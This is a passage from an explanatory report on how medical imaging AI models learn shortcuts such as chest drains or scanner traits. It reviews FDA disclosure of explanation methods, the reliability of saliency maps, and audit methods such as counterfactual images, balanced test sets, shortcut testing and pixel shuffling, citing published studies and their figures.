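Some products have no visible finding to mark on the image. Clairity's software estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram that may not show any cancer yet. The special controls for this device type, as listed by Innolitics (2025), include a technical description of the model and a warning that its output is not intended to guide interpretation of the images. If the model relied partly on the make of the mammography machine, users could not tell from the risk percentage alone.

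### Explanations in the public summaries

Salih and colleagues audited FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and found that 18 devices disclosed an explanation method. That is 3.5% of the 519 summaries they analysed and 1.6% of the 1,105 they screened. Only five submissions used the word "explainability". The methods were mostly generic visualisations, saliency maps or highlighted regions of interest.

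The lower percentage better reflects how often summaries mention an explanation. The team excluded summaries with no evidence on any of the audit's principles, but 128 of the 519 it kept also had none.

The share of devices with an explanation method did not rise steadily. The yearly share never exceeded 5.5%, and in 2023 it was zero. The analysis included about 100 summaries a year on average, so the best year probably had only about half a dozen such devices. The share was 20% among pathology devices, though this may come from a handful of summaries. Several specialties had no devices with an explanation method.

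These numbers seem to conflict with the database of 104 products, at least 20 of which had some form of localization, probably mainly because the two teams counted different things. If Salih's team had counted every box around a suspected lesion, it would almost certainly have found more than 18 devices.

Even so, some of the 18 may not explain anything in the strict sense. The audit's criteria for explainability included confidence scores and probability maps, which are often just part of a device's prediction. For example, a suspicion level from Saige-Dx could count as a confidence score, but it does not show why the software assigned that level.

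The keyword search could also have missed some explanations, since its terms did not include "saliency" or "heatmap". These problems make the figure of 18 approximate, but it would have to be far too low for explanations to be common.

### Explanations as a check for shortcuts

A developer can also use an explanation method privately, before release. For example, the developer of a pneumothorax model could produce saliency maps for 200 X-rays with chest drains and count how many highlight the drain. If 120 did, the developer would then compare the model's results in patients with and without drains. An FDA reviewer could ask to see the same maps. This check would be useful only if the maps reliably reflected what the model used.

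The rule against marks on triage images does not prevent this, because it applies only to what the product shows its users. Whether a product displays a detailed heat map or only a triage flag therefore does not indicate whether it had a careful check of this kind.

Showing the maps to clinicians cannot replace the developer's check either. Radiologists see one map at a time while they are busy with other work, and one highlighted drain does not establish a pattern. Someone would have to collect the maps from many patients and count how many highlight a drain.

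Searches of public summaries and FDA documents for the terms saliency, heatmap, explainability and Grad-CAM (a common technique for making saliency maps) found no case in which a manufacturer or reviewer used an explanation method to look for a shortcut. This is weak evidence, since a summary could describe such a check in other words. Salih and colleagues covered far more summaries, but they do not report whether any of the 18 devices' explanation methods were used to look for shortcuts.

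The Saige-Dx and Annalise summaries are examples of the evidence manufacturers publish, and neither mentions an explanation method as a check on the model. DeepHealth reports that Saige-Dx had similar performance trends across breast densities, ages, racial and ethnic groups, machine manufacturers, and lesion types and sizes. Comparing performance across machine manufacturers could reveal a shortcut based on the machine without using a saliency map.

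The Annalise summary gives an AUC of 0.984 for pneumothorax and lists sensitivity and specificity at five operating points, from 97.1% sensitivity and 88.2% specificity at the lowest to 90.7% and 96.7% at the highest. The test set included patients with other abnormalities, but the summary does not break down the results by abnormality or mention chest drains.

The same summary warns that specificity for pleural effusion may be lower in patients with scarring or thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The manufacturer probably learned this by comparing groups of patients or reviewing false alarms. The summary has no similar warning about drains and pneumothorax, even though Hillis and colleagues had published their finding in 2022. The product's full labelling may include one.

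In its draft guidance, the FDA treats heat maps as part of the user interface, giving them as an example of a display that users might switch on or off. It asks manufacturers to explain in the labelling any visualisation that adds context to the output. It also asks for evidence that users can understand the device. A heat map could meet that standard if radiologists understood what it was supposed to show, even if it misrepresented what had influenced the model.

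In the draft, the agency acknowledges that models may rely on correlations that "may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". It defines transparency as clear communication about a device's performance and design, which does not require an explanation of each result. To address learned confounders, it mainly recommends representative data, separate test sites and subgroup analysis. It does not recommend using an explanation method to find shortcuts in the sections on labelling, data management, model development or public summaries.

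The special controls for triage software do not require one either. They require a detailed description of the algorithm and its limitations, but a manufacturer could write that description without examining which parts of the images influenced the model.

Developers may still use explanation methods such as saliency maps without publishing the results. A 510(k) summary needs only enough detail to explain why the FDA found the device substantially equivalent, and manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. A developer that found a shortcut using saliency maps could retrain the model before applying and submit test results only for the new version.

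Ramnath and Narayanan's trade article *If Your AI Can’t Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?* suggests that confidential applications may contain more about explanations than the summaries do. They write that the FDA, in its letters to applicants, increasingly objects when an application doesn't explain how a model arrives at its output. They describe applications that cover this in a few lines, such as a statement about SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs.

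The article names no products, gives no figures, and opens with a hypothetical example, so it cannot show how common these applications are. Even if its description is accurate, a brief statement about SHAP would not establish that the developer had used SHAP to look for a shortcut.

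## Can explanation methods reveal a shortcut?

Few cleared products show the user an explanation, but anyone with access to a model's internal calculations can apply an explanation method to it. Researchers have found shortcuts this way in models for COVID-19 and skin cancer. But when other researchers planted shortcuts in models, the methods often failed to reveal them to people who did not already know what to look for.

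### How a saliency map works

A model's score for a disease, *F*, depends on the brightness of every pixel in the image *x*. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* gives the formula for the basic saliency map, which is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

saliency of pixel *i* = ∂*F*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

The derivative measures how fast the score changes as a pixel gets brighter. Suppose that brightening a pixel on a chest drain by 0.01 raises the pneumothorax score by 0.002, while brightening a pixel at the edge of the lung by the same amount raises it by 0.0005. The derivatives are 0.2 and 0.05, so the drain pixel is four times as intense on the heat map.

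A derivative describes only small changes, so it can miss a strong influence. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the drain pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. If the pixel's brightness is 0.9, the derivative is zero and the map leaves the drain dark, even though the drain produced the whole score. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this in their COVID-19 audit with a method called Expected Gradients, which gradually turns a reference image into the patient's image and averages the derivatives along the way:

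φᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ]

Here *x*′ is a reference image, α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the change has gone, and E is the average over many values of both. If the drain pixel is black in the reference images, it now gets credit for the full rise from 0 to 1.

Both formulas give one number per pixel. These numbers show where the image affects the score, but not which feature there is responsible. A bright patch where a drain crosses the edge of a collapsed lung could mean that the model uses the drain, the lung edge or both.

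Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, differ in sharpness and contrast. A model could pick up that difference from almost any part of the image. Its saliency map might well highlight the lungs and ribs, which have many edges to compare, and a radiologist would see nothing suspicious.

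### The COVID-19 audit

The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues examined were research models, not medical devices. The team built them to reproduce published models, using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and a large set of negative images from the NIH. Anything that distinguished the two sources could therefore serve as a shortcut.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted places where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19, including the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm.

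The team also trained a pair of networks to make negative images look positive, and the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the image borders. They learned from the images, not from the COVID-19 models, so their changes alone showed only which shortcuts were available. However, the COVID-19 models usually reversed their diagnosis when given the converted images, which suggests that they used many of the same features.

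DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to test the suspicions raised by the maps. The marker swap described earlier increased the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for a negative image and cut them about 280-fold for a positive one. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size increased the negative image's odds more. The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image increased the predicted odds about 700-fold.

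This is good evidence that saliency maps can help an auditor find a shortcut nobody had identified. The case was a favourable one, though, because the markers were small, visible and in places where no disease could be, and the two sources differed so much. The proof came from editing the images, using the maps to decide what to edit.

*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes a related use of synthetic chest X-rays. A radiologist searched synthetic images of each disease for features such as catheters, and three radiologists then found many of the same features in the real X-rays. This method can help a developer find confounders in a dataset, but it does not show that a particular diagnostic model relies on them.

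### The skin cancer audit

Saliency maps work poorly on skin images because colour, texture and pigment patterns overlap or spread across the picture. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images instead. For each of five classifiers, they trained generators to make two slightly altered versions of a photograph, one the classifier called benign and one it called malignant.

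Two dermatologists examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They described the differences in their own words rather than choosing from a fixed list, so they could report features that nobody had suspected.

| Classifier | Status | One influence outside the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic reproduction of a well-known research model | Pinker images looked more benign to it |
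| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version was approved for use in Europe | More textured skin looked more benign |
| Scanoma | Consumer smartphone app | Pinker images looked more malignant |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Consumer smartphone app | Darker surrounding skin looked more malignant |
| SIIM-ISIC | The team's imitation of a competition winner | Darker images and cooler colours affected the score |

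None of the five was FDA-cleared. All five also used features that dermatologists use, and the most common difference between the paired images was darker pigment in the lesion.

The team checked the finding about pink tints by shifting the colour of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. The scores moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' notes, by as much as 0.17 for DeepDerm. This is the strongest kind of evidence, since only the colour changed. It shows that lighting or camera settings can affect the result, but not whether pinkness accompanied benign lesions in the training data. Nobody outside the companies could check that for the two apps, because the developers have not published how they trained them.

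In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, a senior member of the team, says the approach could also work in radiology. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* has since applied the same idea to tissue slides.

The method has limits. A generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so when the surrounding skin looked darker, the dermatologists could not tell which of the two mattered. The generator is also likely to miss features that rarely appear in the photographs, such as an adhesive patch. The method also requires the full model, so DeGrave and colleagues had to leave out other prominent skin classifiers whose developers would not share them.

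### Planted shortcuts

In both audits, nobody knew all the shortcuts in advance, so nobody could tell how many the methods missed. Researchers can solve this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

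They then confirmed that the models relied on the shortcut. A model met this test if adding the planted feature to images from other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the marked class. The clean models used for comparison switched less than 10% of the time.

The team tested four kinds of saliency map by comparing each with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

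| Type of saliency map | Hands, shortcut model | Hands, clean model | Knees, shortcut model | Knees, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably in clean models that did not. On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad gave almost the same result for both kinds of model. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the model was using it, which is why the marker swap in the COVID-19 audit was important.

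The harder task is to notice a problem on images without the tag, where there is nothing to highlight. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the shortcut model and the clean model had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The lower figures may reflect the shortcut, but in practice an auditor has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and maps from two ordinary models can differ just as much. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same type of pneumothorax model twice and found similarities between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the saliency method.

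Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method in which the user names a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the software calculates how strongly the prediction depends on it. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user asked about them. When the user asked only about medical concepts, the results for the shortcut model and the clean model did not differ significantly. Neither this method nor the saliency maps reliably detected the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

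Finally, the team asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted shortcut.

| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
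| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

People who saw saliency maps without a warning rated the clean model 4 and the faulty model 3, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. The participants were judging dogs, so the result may not carry over to radiologists, who know what disease should look like.

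*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this work, argues that the explanations often contain a good deal of information about a planted shortcut, but in a form that people can't see. If so, software that analyses many explanations together might detect shortcuts that a person looking at heat maps would miss.

The choice of method also matters. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three kinds of confounder in chest X-rays and compared Attri-Net, a model with built-in explanations, with five explanation methods that work on existing models. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and Sun and colleagues concluded that both can reliably identify faulty behaviour. These results conflict less with Adebayo's than they appear to, because Sun and colleagues knew which confounders they had planted and measured whether the explanations responded to them, not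 whether an unsuspecting user would notice them.

*Attri-Net* (2024), a follow-up, comes closer to helping such a user. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. Attri-Net produces one summary picture for each disease, and the text was clearly legible in the picture for enlarged hearts, so a user could spot it without already suspecting a room label. A chest drain might be much less obvious in a summary picture because its position varies from patient to patient. Developers also have to build the model this way from the start, so the approach can't explain a product already on sale.

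### Maps that miss the disease

Many studies have tested whether saliency maps mark the disease. Arun and colleagues compared maps from eight methods with the outlines experts had drawn around pneumothoraces and the boxes they had drawn around pneumonia. They scored each map by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a map marks most of the diseased pixels and few others.

| What marked the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
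|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average position of the disease in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumothorax, only one of the eight methods did significantly better than the average position, which uses no information from the patient's own X-ray.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, a similar comparison published by Saporta and colleagues in 2022, tested seven methods against a radiologist, and all seven did significantly worse. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did better than the other six. It fell furthest short of the radiologist on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is discouraging for locating a thin rim of air at the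 top of a lung.

Results can be even worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none highlighted its centre.

These benchmarks relate to shortcuts only indirectly. If a model relies on drains, a map that accurately shows this would score poorly for locating the disease. A poor score could therefore mean either that the map is inaccurate or that the model relies on the wrong feature.

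In a more relevant test, Arun's team replaced a trained model's internal settings with random values, one layer at a time, until the model had lost everything it had learned. A map that reflects what the model learned should change completely. For pneumothorax, five of the eight methods failed this test, including XRAI, which had been the best at locating the disease. A method can therefore produce convincing maps that depend partly on the edges and shapes in the X-ray rather than on the model, and such maps would be a poor guide to a shortcut. Grad-CAM and two versions of guided backpropagation passed for both diseases.

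### Newer methods

Recent work tries to replace inspecting single heat maps with taking measurements across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called OSCAR, which compares three models: the model being audited, a model that predicts the suspected attribute (such as the patient's sex), and a reference model trained on balanced data.

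For each model, OSCAR makes a heat map of every test image, divides the map into blocks and ranks the blocks by importance. It then takes each block's median rank over all images. Finally, it computes a partial correlation, which measures how similar the audited model's block ranks are to the sex model's after controlling for the reference model's. A value near 1 suggests that the audited model relies on the same image regions as a sex classifier, for reasons unrelated to the disease.

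In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers trained models to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 CheXpert images, of which 9,950 showed either women with an effusion or men without one. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced, so the measure tracks the strength of the shortcut. But the original training set was so unbalanced that almost any method should have detected the shortcut, and a real training set would rarely be that extreme.

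The highlighted blocks were spread widely over the chest, perhaps because breast tissue affects much of the image, and this makes the result hard to act on. Achara and colleagues tried to weaken the shortcut by reducing the influence of the suspicious blocks. In photographs of faces, where the shortcut was concentrated in a few areas, this raised one network's accuracy in the worst-affected group from 21% to 75%. On the chest X-rays, the same network's accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and the other network's fell slightly.

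OSCAR also requires someone to suspect a particular attribute, label every patient for it and train a balanced reference model. The reference model is essential because, on the chest X-rays, the plain correlation between the audited model and the sex model hardly changed as the shortcut weakened. A hospital with only the finished product could not carry out this audit.

Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, to successive stages of MedCLIP's image network and measured each probe's confidence in the diagnosis. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts suggested that a localised feature, such as a coloured square, affects the later stages, while noise spread across the image affects the earlier ones.

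For pneumothorax, the groups separated from the thirteenth stage on. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the network's confidence was higher for those labelled as having a drain, which fits a localised shortcut. But this evidence is weak. Confidence also rose late for patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, so a late rise may be how the network recognises the disease. The measure is also based on distance from 0.5, so higher confidence for a healthy patient could mean the network was more certain that there was no pneumothorax. Some of the drain labels were also wrong.

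Pedersen and colleagues found an early rise when they compared two makes of scanner in a Spanish image collection, but the test set included only four patients with a pneumothorax who were scanned on one of the makes. Images from that make also had an "R" in the corner, so they could not tell whether the letter or the scanner's overall image quality caused the rise.

Achara and colleagues report that a probe could recover the patient's sex from the biased effusion model with an AUC of 0.92, but it did almost as well with the balanced model, at 0.91. A model can contain information about a feature without relying on it for the diagnosis, so results from any method that looks for information inside a network call for caution.

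*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adds semi-automated steps to a procedure for finding and correcting shortcuts, because the older version often needed medical experts to label a lot of data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) distinguishes methods that explain one decision from methods that describe a model's overall behaviour. The second kind suits an audit better, since a shortcut is a pattern across many patients.

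### Explanations in front of clinicians

Unlike an auditor, a clinician usually cannot alter the image and rerun the software, and has to decide whether to trust one particular result.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help with that decision in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions.

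| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | 2.9 points higher |
| Normal model with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model, no explanation | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven percentage points. Adding explanations recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Even with heat maps, clinicians were clearly less accurate using the biased model than using no AI. They were answering a survey, and most were not radiologists, who might be quicker to notice a heat map in an odd place.

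Clinicians' opinions of heat maps vary. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanation techniques they tried. One complained that the map did not show whether the software was confident. Eye specialists in a study that Arun and colleagues cite rated guided backpropagation highly. But in Adebayo's clean models, guided backpropagation marked the unused hospital tag more strongly than the other methods did, so a clinician's approval does not show that an explanation would expose a shortcut.

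### Who could use an explanation to find a shortcut

An auditor who has the full model and already suspects that it relies on chest drains can use saliency maps as a quick check. If many maps highlight drains, the next step is to alter the drain in the image or compare suitable patients, since a model without the shortcut may highlight drains too. If few do, the model may still respond to drains in a way the maps don't capture. The maps are most useful for deciding which part of an image to alter.

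An auditor who has the full model but doesn't suspect a particular shortcut has a better chance of finding one with counterfactual images, provided specialists review many of them and describe the differences freely. The skin audit needed ten generators and two dermatologists for five classifiers. Only the manufacturer of a cleared device, or someone it gives the model to, could do this work. A hospital that receives only a triage flag cannot calculate a derivative or train a generator in the same way.

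A radiologist reading an X-ray may occasionally notice that the heat map is centred on a drain and distrust the result. Jabbour's study gives little reason to rely on radiologists noticing this, and most triage products don't show a heat map.

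## Which other tests can find a shortcut before release?

An algorithmic audit is a structured search for the cases a model gets wrong and what those cases have in common. The auditor can do much of this search just by running the model on patients whose diagnoses are known.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps of an audit. The auditors first write down what the software is for and what harm it could do. They list the ways it could fail, rank them by severity and likelihood, and collect the test data, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data. Then they review every error, compare results in subgroups chosen in advance, and try to provoke failures by altering the images. Finally, they decide what to do about the risks they found.

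### An audit of a hip fracture model

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues audited their own hip-fracture detection model. It came from the Adelaide group whose model kept an AUC of 0.99 in Badgeley and colleagues' matched test. On 400 emergency X-rays, half showing fractures, its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The model's sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity was 99.5%.

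The team also ran the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford. The AUC stayed high at 0.980, but at the preset threshold of 0.62 the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this would make the model clinically unusable there. Restoring the sensitivity required lowering the threshold to 0.0001, which cut specificity from 100% to 87.8%. The drop in sensitivity is a site effect, and nothing in the test links it to a shortcut.

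The planned subgroup analysis, which covered sex, age, and fracture type and position, showed nothing alarming. In patients over 80, for example, the model's AUC dipped to 0.988, but the radiologists also did slightly worse in that group.

The review of errors found more. The model made only ten mistakes on the 400 images, and a radiologist looked at each one. Several involved abnormal bones, so the team searched the whole set for similar images. They found six cases of either Paget's disease (which deforms bone) or a badly misshapen hip joint. The model was wrong on three of the six, compared with seven of the other 394.

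With so few cases, the true error rate for abnormal bones could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The team also defined the group after seeing the errors, which makes it more likely that the pattern arose by chance. Liu and colleagues advise treating such findings as tentative until a larger sample confirms them.

Neither the abnormal bones nor the Stanford result points to a shortcut, but the audit had little ability to detect one. The records did not include the scanner model or imaging settings, so nobody could compare results by scanner. All 400 test images came from the emergency department, compared with only 47% of the X-rays used for development. If the model had learned to tell emergency patients from other patients, that would not have helped it in this test, and the audit would not have revealed the shortcut.

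Reviewing errors can also miss a shortcut because the reviewer may have to notice something that isn't there. The invented model that flags every chest drain and nothing else would miss 150 pneumothoraces, none of which would have a drain. Liu and colleagues recommend looking at correctly analysed cases as well, which would help here because all 850 detected pneumothoraces would show a drain.

### Test sets that break the link

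An auditor who already suspects a feature can choose test images in which it no longer accompanies the disease. In a balanced test set, the feature is equally common in patients with and without the disease. In an inverted set, it is more common in patients without it. For the invented model that sees only drains, the AUC follows directly from the mix of patients:

AUC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) / 2

Here *a* is the share of pneumothorax images with a drain, and *b* is the share of other images with one. If *a* is 85% and *b* is 5%, the AUC is 0.90. It falls to 0.50 in a balanced set, where the two shares are equal, and to 0.10 if the original shares are swapped.

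Müller and Berens tried both kinds of test set on models they had deliberately trained on confounded data. In one experiment, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis of pleural effusion in 95% of the training images. In the other, an artificial noise pattern accompanied drusen (small deposits beneath the retina) just as often.

| Test set | AUC for effusion | AUC for drusen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.99 |
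| Balanced | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Inverted | 0.46 | 0.74 |

For effusion, comparing results on the original and balanced test sets would not have revealed the shortcut, probably because sex and effusion were only weakly linked in the original set, so balancing changed little. The inverted set revealed the shortcut clearly, but results on it do not estimate how the model would perform in practice, because no hospital has such an odd mix of patients.

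Like Badgeley's matching, both kinds of test set cover only features that someone has recorded.

### Recognising a feature without relying on it

People can label drains because they are visible, but other features leave no mark that a person can see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists had generally thought almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even those from new hospitals, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

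"AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging" found no ordinary explanation for how models predict race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. In most cases, one-ninth of a chest X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, so a developer could not remove the information by cropping.

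The result may not apply to every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes similar experiments on ultrasound videos of the heart. Those models predicted age and sex well. They predicted race much less accurately, and apparently only through known confounders.

Gichoya's team trained their models to recognise race. Their experiments show that a disease model could pick up this information, but they don't show that it bases a diagnosis on it. Similarly, a radiologist can usually tell a man's chest X-ray from a woman's without letting that affect the diagnosis.

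Researchers say a model encodes a feature when they can recover that feature from the network's internal values. Müller and Berens compared two ways of correcting their effusion model. After one correction, a simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex with 67% accuracy from the part of the network used for the diagnosis. After the other, accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected by guessing. Yet the two corrected models had nearly the same AUC on the inverted test set, 0.84 and 0.85, so the sex information left in the first model evidently did little harm.

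### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a direct test of whether encoding an attribute affects a model's errors. They vary how strongly the model encodes the attribute and check whether its errors change.

The researchers took a model that detects pleural effusion on the NIH chest X-rays and gave it a second task, predicting the patient's age. By changing how much the second task influenced training, they could push the network to encode age strongly or to discard it. They trained 125 versions, five at each of 25 settings. For each version, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could recover age from the network and how much the model's errors varied with patient age.

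Their measure of unevenness is

*s* = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

where β₁ is the change, per year of age, in the log-odds that the model flags a patient who has the disease, and β₀ is the same for patients who don't. If *s* is 0, age makes no consistent difference. If *s* is 0.0384, the odds of a flag change by a factor of e^0.384 over ten years, or about 47%.

In the last step, the team correlated the two measurements across the 125 versions. They did this for the original training data and for two altered sets. In the table, a positive correlation means versions that encoded more about age had more uneven errors.

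| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The test found a weak age shortcut in the original data, a strong one where the team had deliberately added it, and none where they had removed the link. The biased data produced the highest AUC, so an ordinary internal test would have ranked the worst models highest.

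How well a model encoded age would, on its own, have been a poor guide to shortcut learning. Brown and colleagues selected versions of the model from which they could recover age equally well, to within about nine years. Those trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data.

The method also found that a model for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. For acne, the correlation was not significant, even though patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its errors were very uneven. Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut probably caused the unevenness, such as acne looking different in older people. That conclusion is shaky because the acne correlation was 0.18, only slightly below the 0.22 that counted as a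 shortcut for effusion.

Shortcut testing requires the training data, the age of every patient and enough computing power to train the model many times. It examines the training process, so it can show that the process tends to produce a shortcut but not how much the finished product depends on it. A developer could use the same method to test for drains if someone had labelled them, but it can't find a feature that nobody has identified.

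### Estimating accuracy elsewhere by shuffling pixels

In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that developers can run without suspecting a particular shortcut or having outside data. The developer trains a model in the usual way and records its AUC, then trains the same kind of model on images with randomly shuffled pixels. Shuffling destroys every shape, including the lungs, and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark.

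If the second model still does better than chance, it must be using that mix, which often reflects the scanner or its settings. The method subtracts this advantage from the original result:

estimated AUC elsewhere = AUC on normal images − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

Ong Ly and colleagues compared the estimates with results on data from other hospitals. Five of their training sets illustrate the range. MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of chest X-rays from Boston.

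| Training data | AUC, normal | AUC, shuffled | Estimate | Measured elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 and 0.76 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The most impressive result is in the COVID-19 row, where a model with a nearly perfect AUC on internal data scored only 0.64 on external data, and the method predicted this drop without using any external images. Across all the datasets, the normal AUC was too high by 0.20 on average, while the method's estimate was too low by 0.04. Some of the estimate's errors cancel out in that average, but its typical error is still only about 0.05 when direction is ignored.

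The method was less useful where the model already transferred well. For CheXpert, the uncorrected AUC of 0.79 was closer to both outside results than the method's estimate was. For heart tracings, the estimate greatly understated the model's performance.

Disease can also change the mix of light and dark in an image. Fluid around the lung, for example, makes part of an X-ray whiter, so the method may mistake a real sign of disease for a shortcut. To check this, the team tested the models trained on shuffled images on shuffled images from other hospitals. The average AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Little of what the models had learned worked at other hospitals, which supports the method's assumption.

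The estimate would probably miss a model's reliance on chest drains. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that objects such as rulers or electrocardiogram leads change the mix of pixels enough to be detected, but a thin tube covers only a small part of a chest X-ray. If drains help a model at every hospital, its AUC will also be high at other hospitals, so even a perfect estimate of that AUC would give no warning. The estimate also doesn't cover the operating point. The hip fracture model kept its AUC at Stanford but still missed a quarter of the fractures.

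### Whether a repair carries over to new hospitals

A developer who finds a shortcut before release can try to remove it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such repairs last. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using several methods designed to stop a model from depending on age, sex or race. They measured success mainly by how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

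On new images from Boston, an ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. The best repair methods nearly closed this gap with little loss of AUC.

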